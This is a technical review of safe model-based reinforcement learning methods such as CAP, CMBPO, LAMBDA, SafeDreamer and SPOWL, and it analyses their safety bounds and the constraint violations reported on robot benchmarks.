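Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds on the simulation lemma. By that lemma, the true cost exceeds the predicted cost by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average one-step underestimate $\Delta$. The agent can't compute $\Delta$ without knowing the real environment, but it can try to bound it. Suppose the future cost $V_c$ always lies between 0 and $\beta$, and the total-variation error of the model's prediction for state $s$ and action $a$ is at most $u(s,a)$. Then $\Delta(s,a) \le \beta\,u(s,a)$. CAP adds this worst case to the cost of each step:

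$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\beta\,u(s,a)$$

and requires the expected inflated cost in the model to stay within the limit $d$. By the lemma,

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\tilde c}^{\text{model}}(\pi) \;\le\; d$$

so any policy that passes the stricter test in the model also meets the original limit in the real environment.

In a made-up example, a robot with a cost limit of 25 can take a familiar route with a predicted cost of 22 or a shortcut it has hardly explored, with a predicted cost of 15. If the penalties add up to 1 along the familiar route and 14 along the shortcut, the inflated costs are 23 and 29, so the robot has to take the familiar route. If later data from around the shortcut reduce its penalty to 8, its inflated cost falls to 23 and the robot may use it.

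### How cautious the guarantee is

The method needs a value of $u$ that is at least as large as the model's true error. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues use

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the inflated limit is safe. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ extends this to all $K$ policies produced during training. The agent then has no training violations at all with high probability, if a violation means a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

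This guarantee requires extreme caution. The paper's test world is a grid with 64 states and four actions. With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula becomes $u = \sqrt{73.9/n}$, so the agent must try an action about 74 times in the same state before $u$ falls below 1. A total-variation error cannot exceed 1, so until then the formula provides no information about that action. Covering 30 successive policies raises the number of tries to about 101.

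Even when $u$ is 1, the penalty is far too large to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and step costs of 0 or 1, $\beta$ can be as large as 100, so the penalty can reach 99 per step. The limit in the gridworld was 0.1, evidently an average cost per step. A policy with no cost of its own would meet that limit only after about 70 million visits to each state-action pair it uses. If the future cost never differed by more than 1 between states ($\beta = 1$), the policy would still need about 7,200 visits to each pair. The whole experiment collected 15,000 steps, an average of 59 for each of the 256 pairs.

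Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint, so in the gridworld they use $u = \kappa/\sqrt{n}$ with an adjustable scale $\kappa$. The theorem's formula corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 8.6, but the largest fixed value they tested was 0.1. The proof does not cover penalties that small, so the evidence that the tested version is safe is experimental.

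The theorem also cannot guarantee the safety of an agent that has no data, because the penalty would be infinite everywhere. Such an agent must first gather some experience another way, and CAP uses a random policy for this.

### Letting real costs set the penalty

The right scale depends on the task and on how much the agent has learned. CAP adjusts it after every real episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

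where $\hat J_c$ is the cost of the episode and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The agent becomes more cautious after an episode above the limit and less cautious after one below it. A model error that the agent failed to anticipate therefore still has an effect, through the real cost that it causes.

The paper calls this rule a proportional-integral controller, but the formula contains only the integral part. A plain Lagrangian method updates its multiplier $\lambda$ by the same rule, so $\kappa$ can lag behind the cost just as $\lambda$ can. Unlike $\lambda$, which multiplies all cost, $\kappa$ multiplies only the uncertainty, so the extra caution fades as the model improves and the uncertainty shrinks. But if the agent exceeds the limit because the model is wrong where its uncertainty is low, a higher $\kappa$ makes the agent avoid unfamiliar places without correcting the mistake.

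With a cost limit of zero, the controller can never lower the penalty, just as a plain Lagrangian method can never lower its multiplier.

Ma and colleagues compared this controller with fixed values of $\kappa$ on 100 randomly generated grids. A move went in a random direction 20% of the time, and each training run had 30 rounds. In each round, the agent collected 500 steps with its current policy, refitted the model and used linear programming to find the best policy under the inflated cost.

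| Penalty scale $\kappa$ | Final return | Final cost (limit 0.1) | Unsafe policies per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.50 | 0.097 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive | 0.49 | 0.098 | 0 |

Without a penalty, about a third of the policies were unsafe, although the average final cost was within the limit. A fixed penalty prevented most of these violations but lowered the return. The adaptive penalty had no violations in any of the 100 runs and lost almost no return. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the standard deviation (2.5) was much larger than the mean (0.7), so a few grids probably accounted for most of the violations. A scale that is too low for those grids may be needlessly strict on others, and the controller can adjust the scale for each grid.

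The count of zero violations should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, Ma and colleagues say that CAP's first policy earned more on average than the best safe policy because CAP may violate the constraint at initialisation. This fits a count of zero only if the count leaves out the first policy or the plotted return is an estimate. Second, they say that the exact expected cost is unavailable in larger environments, which suggests that the gridworld controller was given it. A real agent would have to estimate it from noisy episodes.

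### A runner with a speed limit and a car that skids

For robots with continuous states and actions, the agent can't count visits or solve a linear program, so CAP plans with the *constrained cross-entropy method*. In the version for robot states, the planner draws 500 random action sequences of 30 steps and simulates each in the model. It keeps the 50 with the highest reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit, or the 50 with the lowest cost if fewer than 50 qualify. It then draws new sequences that resemble these, and repeats the process for five rounds.

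The uncertainty term $u$ also changes. Each of five networks predicts a next state and a standard deviation, and $u$ is the largest of these standard deviations. This is a heuristic, since all five networks can predict small standard deviations and still be wrong about the next state. The agent also learns the cost function from data, and $u$ does not measure errors in the learned function.

Ma and colleagues tested this version on two tasks with 1,000-step episodes. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot earns reward for running forward, and its cost is its speed. The cost limit of 152 corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.5, so a robot that runs steadily at the limit earns a return of at most about 1,500. In Car-Racing, the agent steers a car using images of the track. Each step with a skid adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is zero, so a single skid makes the episode a violation.

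The agents trained for different lengths of time, so the table converts their violation counts into shares of all training episodes. FOCOPS is another model-free method for constrained problems, and PPO ignores the constraint.

| Task | Method | Episodes | Violating episodes | Share | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | first 100 | 0 | 0% | 670 |
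| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 10.8% | 1,437 |
| HalfCheetah | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 202.8 | 20.3% | 1,591 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,000 | 378 | 37.8% | 2,791 |
| Car-Racing | CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 46.7% | 21.7 |
| Car-Racing | PPO-Lagrangian | first 200 | 101.3 | 50.7% | −3.2 |
| Car-Racing | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 101.3 | 10.1% | −3.2 |
| Car-Racing | FOCOPS | first 200 | 172 | 86.0% | 16.2 |
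| Car-Racing | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 581 | 58.1% | 23.4 |
| Car-Racing | PPO | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5% | 32.7 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP and PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost the same return, but CAP had 64 times fewer violations during training. Shorter training accounts for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 6.4 comes from fewer violations per episode, so CAP's agent also behaved more safely while it learned.

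After 100 episodes each, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations and CAP had 1.7, which reverses the ranking. Ma and colleagues explain that the model-free agents had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in 12% of its remaining 900 episodes.

On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating the constraint after 200 episodes because its car had stopped moving. Its overall violation share of 10.1% is the lowest in that half of the table, but the policy is useless. FOCOPS is a better comparison because its final return was slightly higher than CAP's. FOCOPS had 6.2 times as many violations as CAP, with a factor of 5 due to longer training and only 1.2 due to a higher violation rate.

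### The model without the penalty

The ablations test whether the learned model alone would have been enough. The row "no constraint" refers to a planner that only maximises reward.

| Penalty scale $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing: return | Car-Racing: violations in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2,331 | 78.7 | 40.3 | 194.3 |
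| 0 | 1,588 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

On HalfCheetah, the planner without a penalty violated the limit in 80% of episodes, about as often as the planner with no constraint. Its average cost was still 198 at the end of training. It had nearly as many violations in 100 episodes as PPO-Lagrangian had in 1,000. Using a model therefore reduced real data by a factor of ten but prevented hardly any violations, probably because the planner exploited the model's errors.

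The case for the controller is less clear than in the gridworld. A fixed $\kappa$ of 1 had fewer violations than the adaptive version on both tasks, although Ma and colleagues write that the adaptive version has far fewer than all fixed values. The fixed value was also slower, with three quarters of the adaptive version's return on HalfCheetah and less than a third on Car-Racing. On HalfCheetah, the controller started at 1, which turned out to be safe, and relaxing it led to both the higher return and 1.7 violations.

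A designer who wants a fixed value has to find it first. Trying 0.1 on the real robot would have caused 70 violations before anyone knew that 1 was better. *CSPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in a related family of methods, which penalise the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. It reports that these methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which can make the agent too conservative.

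### Predicting only the change in cost

CMBPO, which runs CPO mostly on branched rollouts, uses the model in a different way. CAP asks the model for a policy's entire cost. CMBPO starts from the real cost of the current policy $\pi$ and asks the model only how that cost would change under a new policy $\pi'$. Zanger and colleagues derive the bound

$$J_c(\pi') \le J_c(\pi) + \frac{L_c(\pi')}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\,\delta_{\max}\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \epsilon = \epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)$$

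$L_c$ is the predicted effect of the new policy's different actions and plays the same role as the surrogate cost in CPO. The policy change $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest total-variation error. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates.

Every term of $\epsilon$ contains $\epsilon_\pi$, so if the policy stays the same, its cost does too, however bad the model is. If the policy changes only a little, model error can raise the cost only by a limited amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_m$ at 0.01, the last term of the bound is about $12\,\delta_{\max}$. With a perfect model it would be about $4\,\delta_{\max}$, so in this example the model error triples the possible excess.

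The bound is too loose to use directly, for much the same reasons as CPO's. It relies on maxima over all states and actions, which nobody can compute for a robot. CMBPO replaces these maxima with averages and limits the policy change and the model error separately. CPO's trust region already limits the policy change. To limit the model error, CMBPO first estimates it from disagreement among the models in its ensemble.

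### Measuring and limiting disagreement

CMBPO trains seven networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. The disagreement at a state and action is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions, averaged over all pairs of networks. For two predictions of a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, this divergence is

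$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose two networks predict a robot's position with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If their means are 1 mm apart, the divergence is 0.005, and if they are 2 cm apart, it is 2. The measure compares the networks' disagreement with the noise they predict, so it does not depend on the units. It can't detect errors that all the networks share, such as the poorly learned rewards that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found in MBPO.

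CMBPO uses the measure to decide how much real data to mix into each policy update. If $\bar D$ is the average disagreement over the simulated steps, the share $\alpha$ of real data must satisfy

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar D \le d_m$$

where $d_m$ is a limit set at the start of training. On AntSafe, the task in which the Ant has to keep its distance from walls, training began with 40% real data. The limit was therefore 0.6 times the initial disagreement. If the disagreement doubles, the real share rises to 70%, and if it falls to 60% of its first value, simulated data are enough. The simulated steps themselves become no more accurate when the share rises, but they have less influence on the update.

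A second rule ends a rollout when its accumulated disagreement exceeds a limit $d_H$. The designer chooses an initial typical rollout length, 5 steps on two tasks and 7 on the third, and sets $d_H$ to the disagreement that accumulates over that many steps in the first model. If the disagreement per step later halves, rollouts last twice as long. Rollouts can therefore run long in familiar areas but may end after one step in unexplored ones.

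Like MBPO, CMBPO starts rollouts from recorded states, but CPO's update assumes that the current policy would visit those states. CMBPO therefore gives more weight, when selecting starting states, to trajectories from past policies that resemble the current one. The weight falls exponentially with the divergence between the two policies, so a trajectory from a policy at a divergence of 1 gets about an eighth of the weight of one from an identical policy.

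Zanger and colleagues replaced each rule with a fixed setting tuned by search, and ran four seeds per variant. Full CMBPO satisfied constraints better and reached a higher final return than both variants. Most of the benefit came from the rule for ending rollouts. When they instead lengthened rollouts on a fixed schedule, the estimates of future reward and cost often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. Their explanation is that short rollouts limit model error but make learning depend more on the critic, whose own errors can then compound.

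The effect of adapting the share of real data was less certain. With a constant 3% of real data on AntCircle, the agent showed a slight tendency to settle on a poor policy. Zanger and colleagues are sceptical of that result because scores on this task varied widely between runs.

### Fewer steps or safer steps?

The total cost before reaching a target return is the number of steps multiplied by the average cost per step, so CMBPO's savings over its model-free competitors can be split into these two factors, like CAP's. Zanger and colleagues report that CMBPO needed 10 to 20 times fewer steps, and the last two columns show what this implies for its relative cost per step. A value below 1 means that CMBPO's steps were safer on average than its competitors'.

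| Task | Compared with | Total cost lower by a factor of | Relative cost per step, 10 times fewer steps | Relative cost per step, 20 times fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe | CPO | 29 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| AntSafe | PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| AntSafe | TRPO-Lagrangian | 21 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetahSafe | CPO | 1.7 | 5.8 | 12 |
| HalfCheetahSafe | PPO-Lagrangian | 8.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
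| HalfCheetahSafe | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| AntCircle | CPO | 22 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| AntCircle | PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| AntCircle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

On the two Ant tasks, CMBPO had fewer constraint violations mostly because it took fewer steps. At best, it had about a third as many violations per step as CPO, and on AntCircle it may have had slightly more per step than the Lagrangian methods. On HalfCheetahSafe, it had more violations per step in every comparison.

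These figures are rough because the factor of 10 to 20 summarises several tasks and there were few seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, Zanger and colleagues put the efficiency gain at a factor of 10 to 100. If it were 100, CMBPO would have had more than three times the cost per step in all nine comparisons, which would fit with it keeping to the limit less steadily during training.

CAP lowered the violation rate on HalfCheetah, while CMBPO generally did not lower it, though the two were tested on different tasks and compared with different methods. Their different uses of uncertainty may explain the results. CAP raises the predicted cost of uncertain steps, which gives the agent a reason to avoid states where the model's predictions are uncertain. CMBPO ends uncertain rollouts or gives them less weight. This corrects the agent's cost estimate by keeping bad predictions out of the update, but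 it adds no safety margin and gives the agent no reason to avoid those states.

A margin discourages the agent from collecting the data that would make the margin unnecessary. CAP depends on its controller to relax the penalty, which the controller can't do when the limit is zero.

### Planning for the most pessimistic network

An agent can also be cautious without a penalty scale. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a planner similar to CAP's, with an ensemble of four or five networks. The planner averages a plan's reward over the networks, but at each step it takes the highest cost any network predicts. If one network out of five predicts contact with a hazard, the planner treats the plan as unsafe.

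Rejecting a plan when any of the five networks predicts danger makes missed dangers much less likely but causes more false alarms. Suppose each network misses a real danger 20% of the time and wrongly predicts one in 5% of safe plans. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the danger only 0.03% of the time, but the planner would reject 23% of safe plans. Their errors are not independent because the networks are trained on overlapping data, so the actual reduction in missed dangers is smaller.

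Liu and colleagues compared the robust planner with two others that used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for each violation. They counted unsafe steps during the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym's goal tasks, with three seeds per task.

| Task | Robust planner | Cross-entropy planner with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
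| Point, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Even on the harder Point task, the robust planner averaged 23 unsafe steps per 1,000 while it was still learning, just under the customary limit of 25. The comparison does not show how much of the robust planner's advantage is due to the worst-case rule, because this planner also discards every unsafe plan as long as it has a safe one, while the other two can accept an unsafe plan with a high reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to this difference in how the planners treat unsafe plans.

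They also report that their approach needs 40 times fewer steps than model-free methods, but their own figures, 4 million steps for TRPO-Lagrangian and about 10,000 for the planners, give a factor of 400. The planners may need fewer steps partly because they gave their robot the relative coordinates of nearby objects instead of the usual lidar readings, and coordinates are easier for a model to predict. This change may have mattered a great deal, given CMBPO's poor results in Safety Gym.

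Ma and colleagues describe CAP without a penalty as the method of Liu and colleagues, but CAP's objective uses an expected cost instead of the highest predicted cost. The 80 violations on HalfCheetah are therefore weak evidence against the robust planner.

### A limit on the unlucky cases

The method of Yu and colleagues, Distributional Reachability Policy Optimization (DRPO), uses something between the average and the worst case. For each state and action, a network predicts the worst violation that lies ahead. In the driving tasks, this is how far the robot will enter a hazard, with a negative number if it stays clear. Because the models in the ensemble lead to different futures, the network predicts a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and DRPO requires

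$$\mu + z\sigma \le 0$$

With $z = 2$, about 98% of the predicted futures must be free of violations. Suppose the robot expects to clear a hazard by 30 cm. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the left side is −10 cm, and the action is acceptable. If it is 20 cm, the left side is +10 cm, and a backup policy takes over.

Yu and colleagues tested DRPO with five seeds on a cart with a pole, a simulated quadrotor that follows a circle between a floor and a ceiling, and the Safety Gym goal task with the Point and Car robots. Over 50 or 100 training episodes, DRPO had fewer violations than seven competitors, including MBPO and SMBPO, on all four tasks, though its return was sometimes slightly lower. The three model-based methods had fewer violations than the model-free ones after the same number of steps. In CAP's HalfCheetah experiment, the model-based methods had more violations at equal steps,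 but an untrained runner doesn't break its constraint as soon as an untrained quadrotor or cart does.

In their ablations, accounting for uncertainty and using the backup policy each reduced violations, and combining them reduced violations further. On the Car task without the backup policy, raising $z$ from −1 to 3 reduced the number of unsafe episodes and hardly changed the return, a better trade-off than CAP's fixed penalties achieved. Yu and colleagues think the return stayed stable because the model soon became accurate, after which $\sigma$ was small and the choice of $z$ mattered little.

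### Later comparisons

Independent tests of these methods are scarce. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists new implementations of CAP, robust cross-entropy planning and SMBPO in its software library, so other researchers can rerun all three. It does not list CMBPO.

Large comparisons since then have mostly left out learned models. In 2025, Wagner and colleagues compared their algorithm with ten earlier ones, all model-free. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) evaluates only methods that learn from fresh data at each update, most of them built on PPO. One stated reason is to keep the comparison of constraint-handling methods controlled. Neither study confirms or contradicts the 2021 results, and the evidence for CAP and CMBPO still comes mainly from their developers' experiments.

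Newer methods still use ensembles to estimate uncertainty. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes a method that trains its ensemble on existing data before the agent starts to learn. This method had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with on several MuJoCo robots. On the one-legged Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations and earned more reward by ignoring the constraint. These results come from ten evaluation episodes after each training update, so they exclude violations that occurred while the agent was collecting data.

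A comparison in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) suggests that model-based caution can still greatly reduce return. The model-based agent SafeDreamer had very few violations but much lower rewards than less cautious methods. It made no progress on goal tasks with the four-legged Ant and Doggo robots, while model-free agents learned both tasks within 5 million steps.

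## World models for camera images and partly observed tasks

The learned models described so far mostly predict a short list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. In CMBPO and SMBPO, an engineer's rule then classifies each predicted state as safe or unsafe. A robot that steers by camera receives images instead. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and no simple formula can determine from them whether, for example, the robot is touching a vase.

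### What an image leaves out

A model could predict the next image pixel by pixel, but most pixels show floor and walls. If a distant hazard covers 12 of the image's 4,096 pixels, a model that leaves out the hazard can still predict 99.7% of the pixels correctly.

An image also leaves out part of the state. A single frame doesn't show how fast the robot is moving, and a forward-facing camera doesn't show a pillar behind the robot. If the robot is about to reverse, a model that uses only the current image must predict the same outcome whether or not the pillar is there, because the view ahead is the same. This is called *state aliasing*, and the remedy is to remember earlier frames.

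### How a latent world model works

A *latent world model* compresses each observation into a small code and makes its predictions in the space of codes. The agents LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both use a design called the Recurrent State-Space Model. In SafeDreamer's version, the model's state consists of a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

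The model computes its memory from the previous memory, code and action. The encoder $q$ computes the code $z_t$ from the memory and the new observation $o_t$, while the predictor $p$ computes a prediction $\hat z_t$ of the code from the memory alone. Decoders then use the memory and code to predict the reward and cost and reconstruct the image. Training reduces the decoders' errors and brings $\hat z_t$ closer to $z_t$.

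A simulated rollout has no new images, so at every step the model uses its guess in place of the code, and the decoders predict the reward and cost from it. If the robot has driven past a pillar, the memory can still contain information about the pillar, so the cost decoder can predict a collision when the simulated robot reverses. Both agents start their rollouts from the codes of recorded sequences, simulate 15 steps, and use critics to estimate the reward and cost beyond that.

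### LAMBDA: the best case for reward, the worst case for cost

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, built LAMBDA on the observation that many different models fit the same data. Training several large world models would take a lot of memory. LAMBDA instead trains one and uses the weights that it passes through during training to estimate a distribution of plausible weights. It draws five models $\theta$ from this distribution and looks for a policy that solves

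$$\max_\pi \max_\theta J_r(\pi,\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta'} J_c(\pi,\theta') \le d$$

The highest reward and the highest cost may come from different models. Suppose the five models predict returns of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 for a route past some hazards, and costs of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30. LAMBDA assigns the route a return of 14, which encourages the agent to try it, but also a cost of 30, which exceeds a limit of 25. An agent that averaged the models' predictions would expect a cost of 15 and accept the route.

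LAMBDA's rule is less strict than the one in Liu and colleagues' robust planner, which takes the highest predicted cost separately at each step. If one model predicts a collision only at step 3 and another predicts one only at step 9, the robust planner counts two collisions, while LAMBDA counts one.

LAMBDA enforces the limit with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual multiplier. If $e$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty and the update are

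$$\lambda e + \frac{\mu}{2}e^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \mu e)$$

as long as $\lambda + \mu e$ is not negative, with a coefficient $\mu$ that never decreases. CAP adjusts its penalty according to the real cost of each episode. LAMBDA's multiplier responds to the cost that the world model predicts, so a collision that the model fails to predict does not raise it directly.

### Results in Safety Gym

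As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The agent received images from the robot's viewpoint. Training lasted 1 million steps on the three goal tasks with wheeled robots and 2 million on the others. In the table, final return and cost are averages over 10 separate evaluation episodes, and the cost rate during training is given as cost per 1,000 steps. The last three columns compare this training cost with that of unconstrained PPO.

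| Task | LAMBDA: return | LAMBDA: final cost | LAMBDA: training cost per 1,000 steps | LAMBDA, share of PPO's | TRPO-Lagrangian, share of PPO's | PPO-Lagrangian, share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, easier | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 | 48% | 41% | 42% |
| Point, goal, harder | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 | 23% | 30% | 35% |
| Car, goal | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 | 70% | 52% | 47% |
| Point, push | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 | 31% | 32% | 25% |
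| Point, buttons | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| Doggo, goal | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 | 77% | 62% | 71% |

LAMBDA was the only method whose final cost was within the limit on all six tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on every task. During training, however, LAMBDA's average cost was above 25 per 1,000 steps on five tasks. After the same number of steps, it had accumulated more cost than both Lagrangian methods on four tasks and less than both on only one.

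The comparison at equal steps favours the Lagrangian methods because they had learned little. On the harder goal task, their returns were 12% and 9% of PPO's, while LAMBDA's was 90%. LAMBDA took about 34,000 unsafe steps in its run on the easier goal task. A model-free agent that stayed exactly at the limit for 10 million steps would take 250,000. LAMBDA's advantage therefore comes from shorter training, as CMBPO's mostly did. The Lagrangian methods also had better sensors than LAMBDA, which had only the camera. Their simulated lidar measures the distance to objects even through other objects.

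That difference probably explains LAMBDA's failure on the push task, where the box hides the goal while the robot pushes it. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely. In another test, they kept the world model but replaced LAMBDA's policy with the planner of Liu and colleagues, which performed considerably worse. They believe this planner cannot find a goal outside the camera's view because it plans only a short way ahead. LAMBDA typically turned the robot until the goal came into view.

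When the agent used the average of the five models instead of the two extremes, its policies were less safe and earned lower returns, and it failed the button task altogether. This supports using the worst-case cost, although the test also changed how reward was treated.

LAMBDA uses a lot of computing time to reduce the time it needs on the robot. It generates about 12 million simulated steps for every real episode, or 12,000 per real step. A million steps with the Point robot would take about half an hour in reality, but training took 18 hours on one graphics processor.

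### SafeDreamer: planning inside the model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, extended DreamerV3, a newer latent world model for maximising reward. SafeDreamer has three variants:

- **Planning only.** Before each action, the agent plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, as CAP does, using 500 action sequences of 15 steps and six rounds of refinement.
- **Planning with a multiplier.** Among the sequences with an acceptable predicted cost, the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted long-term cost. A PID controller sets $\lambda$ from the real costs of past episodes.
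- **Policy only.** The agent trains a policy on simulated rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian, as LAMBDA does, and does no planning while the robot moves.

The planning variant uses a multiplier to address dangers beyond the 15-step horizon. Huang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a planner that had no model error, because it used the real simulator, but also had no critic to estimate later costs. It struggled to stay safe in the button task, where obstacles move. The short horizon may not have been the only cause, because this planner also searched fewer sequences (150).

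The main experiment covered five camera tasks, the same ones LAMBDA used except for Doggo. Each task had five runs of 2 million steps, and the robots had front and rear cameras. The policy-only variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, and its final cost was 94.3% lower. LAMBDA also had a cost limit of 2 here instead of its original 25, so a looser limit does not explain the difference.

The best variant depended on the task. When obstacles moved, planning earned more reward than the trained policy. In the push task, the policy-only variant was the only one that reliably learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The planners had difficulty discovering this with short simulated sequences.

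SafeDreamer also reached low final costs outside these tasks. In Car-Racing, where nearly half of CAP's training episodes contained a skid, SafeDreamer's final policy had an average cost of 0.04. DreamerV3 without a constraint had a cost of 580 and a return only 2% higher. On a racetrack with barriers, SafeDreamer cut the cost from 56 to 0.43 but lowered the return by about a fifth.

The comparison with model-free methods is weaker because it covers only two tasks, both with lists of numbers as observations. SafeDreamer had higher rewards and lower costs on these tasks, but Huang and colleagues had changed the observations to make them easier to model. They also computed predicted costs from the reconstructed observations instead of using the learned cost decoder, so the result provides little evidence about how well a learned cost predictor works.

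### SPOWL: a choice between plan and policy at each step

SPOWL, the method that *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* introduced in June 2025, combines a policy with a planner and chooses between them at every step. It uses lidar and body sensors, not images. Its world model has no decoder for observations and learns to predict the next code, the reward, the cost and their long-term values. The choice works as follows:

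1. Simulate the current policy for three steps, several times over, and compute its average predicted return and cost, including the critics' estimates of what comes later.
2. Draw other action sequences and keep those with at least that return and at most that cost. Refine the best over several rounds.
3. Compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's action. Execute the planned action only if its estimated long-term reward is no lower and its estimated long-term cost is no higher.

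If the policy has a predicted return of 10 and a predicted cost of 2, a plan with a predicted return of 12 and a predicted cost of 1.5 passes the test in step 2. A plan with 15 and 2.5 fails, although its return is higher.

A strict fixed threshold leaves the agent with hardly anything to try early in training, because an untrained policy is unsafe and the critic predicts high costs everywhere. In the experiments, low fixed thresholds stalled learning and higher ones led to a steep rise in violations. With the moving threshold, the agent could explore from the start, and plans supplied over 60% of its actions. But this threshold is relative to the current policy, so while the policy is still dangerous, an equally dangerous plan can pass.

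### Low final cost after costly training

SPOWL's experiments also give numbers for SafeDreamer's training cost, which Huang and colleagues show only as curves. All agents trained for 5 million steps with lidar. Each cell lists the return, the final episode cost and the training cost per 1,000 steps.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, easier | 26.9 / 1.5 / 13 | 12.0 / 10.3 / 16 | 8.5 / 13.5 / 22 |
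| Point, goal, harder | 13.7 / 4.8 / 28 | 5.2 / 0 / 22 | 1.8 / 35.9 / 40 |
| Point, push | 18.7 / 1.8 / 10 | 12.5 / 7.3 / 7 | 1.5 / 33.5 / 12 |
| Point, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 / 27 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 16 | 0.2 / 43.7 / 40 |
| Car, goal | 31.3 / 1.0 / 11 | 6.6 / 0 / 13 | 3.5 / 7.5 / 21 |
| Doggo, goal | 19.0 / 0.3 / 29 | 1.1 / 0 / 26 | 0 / 0 / 25 |
| Ant, goal | 38.9 / 2.0 / 28 | 0.2 / 0 / 22 | 0.2 / 0 / 22 |

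Methods with near-zero final cost still had high cumulative cost. SPOWL's final cost was between 0.3 and 5.4, but its robots averaged 10 to 29 unsafe steps per 1,000 over all of training. For the Car robot, that amounts to about 56,500 unsafe steps, compared with about 5,000 if it had been as safe throughout training as it was at the end. SafeDreamer's final cost was zero on four tasks, but it averaged 13 to 26 unsafe steps per 1,000 on them over training.

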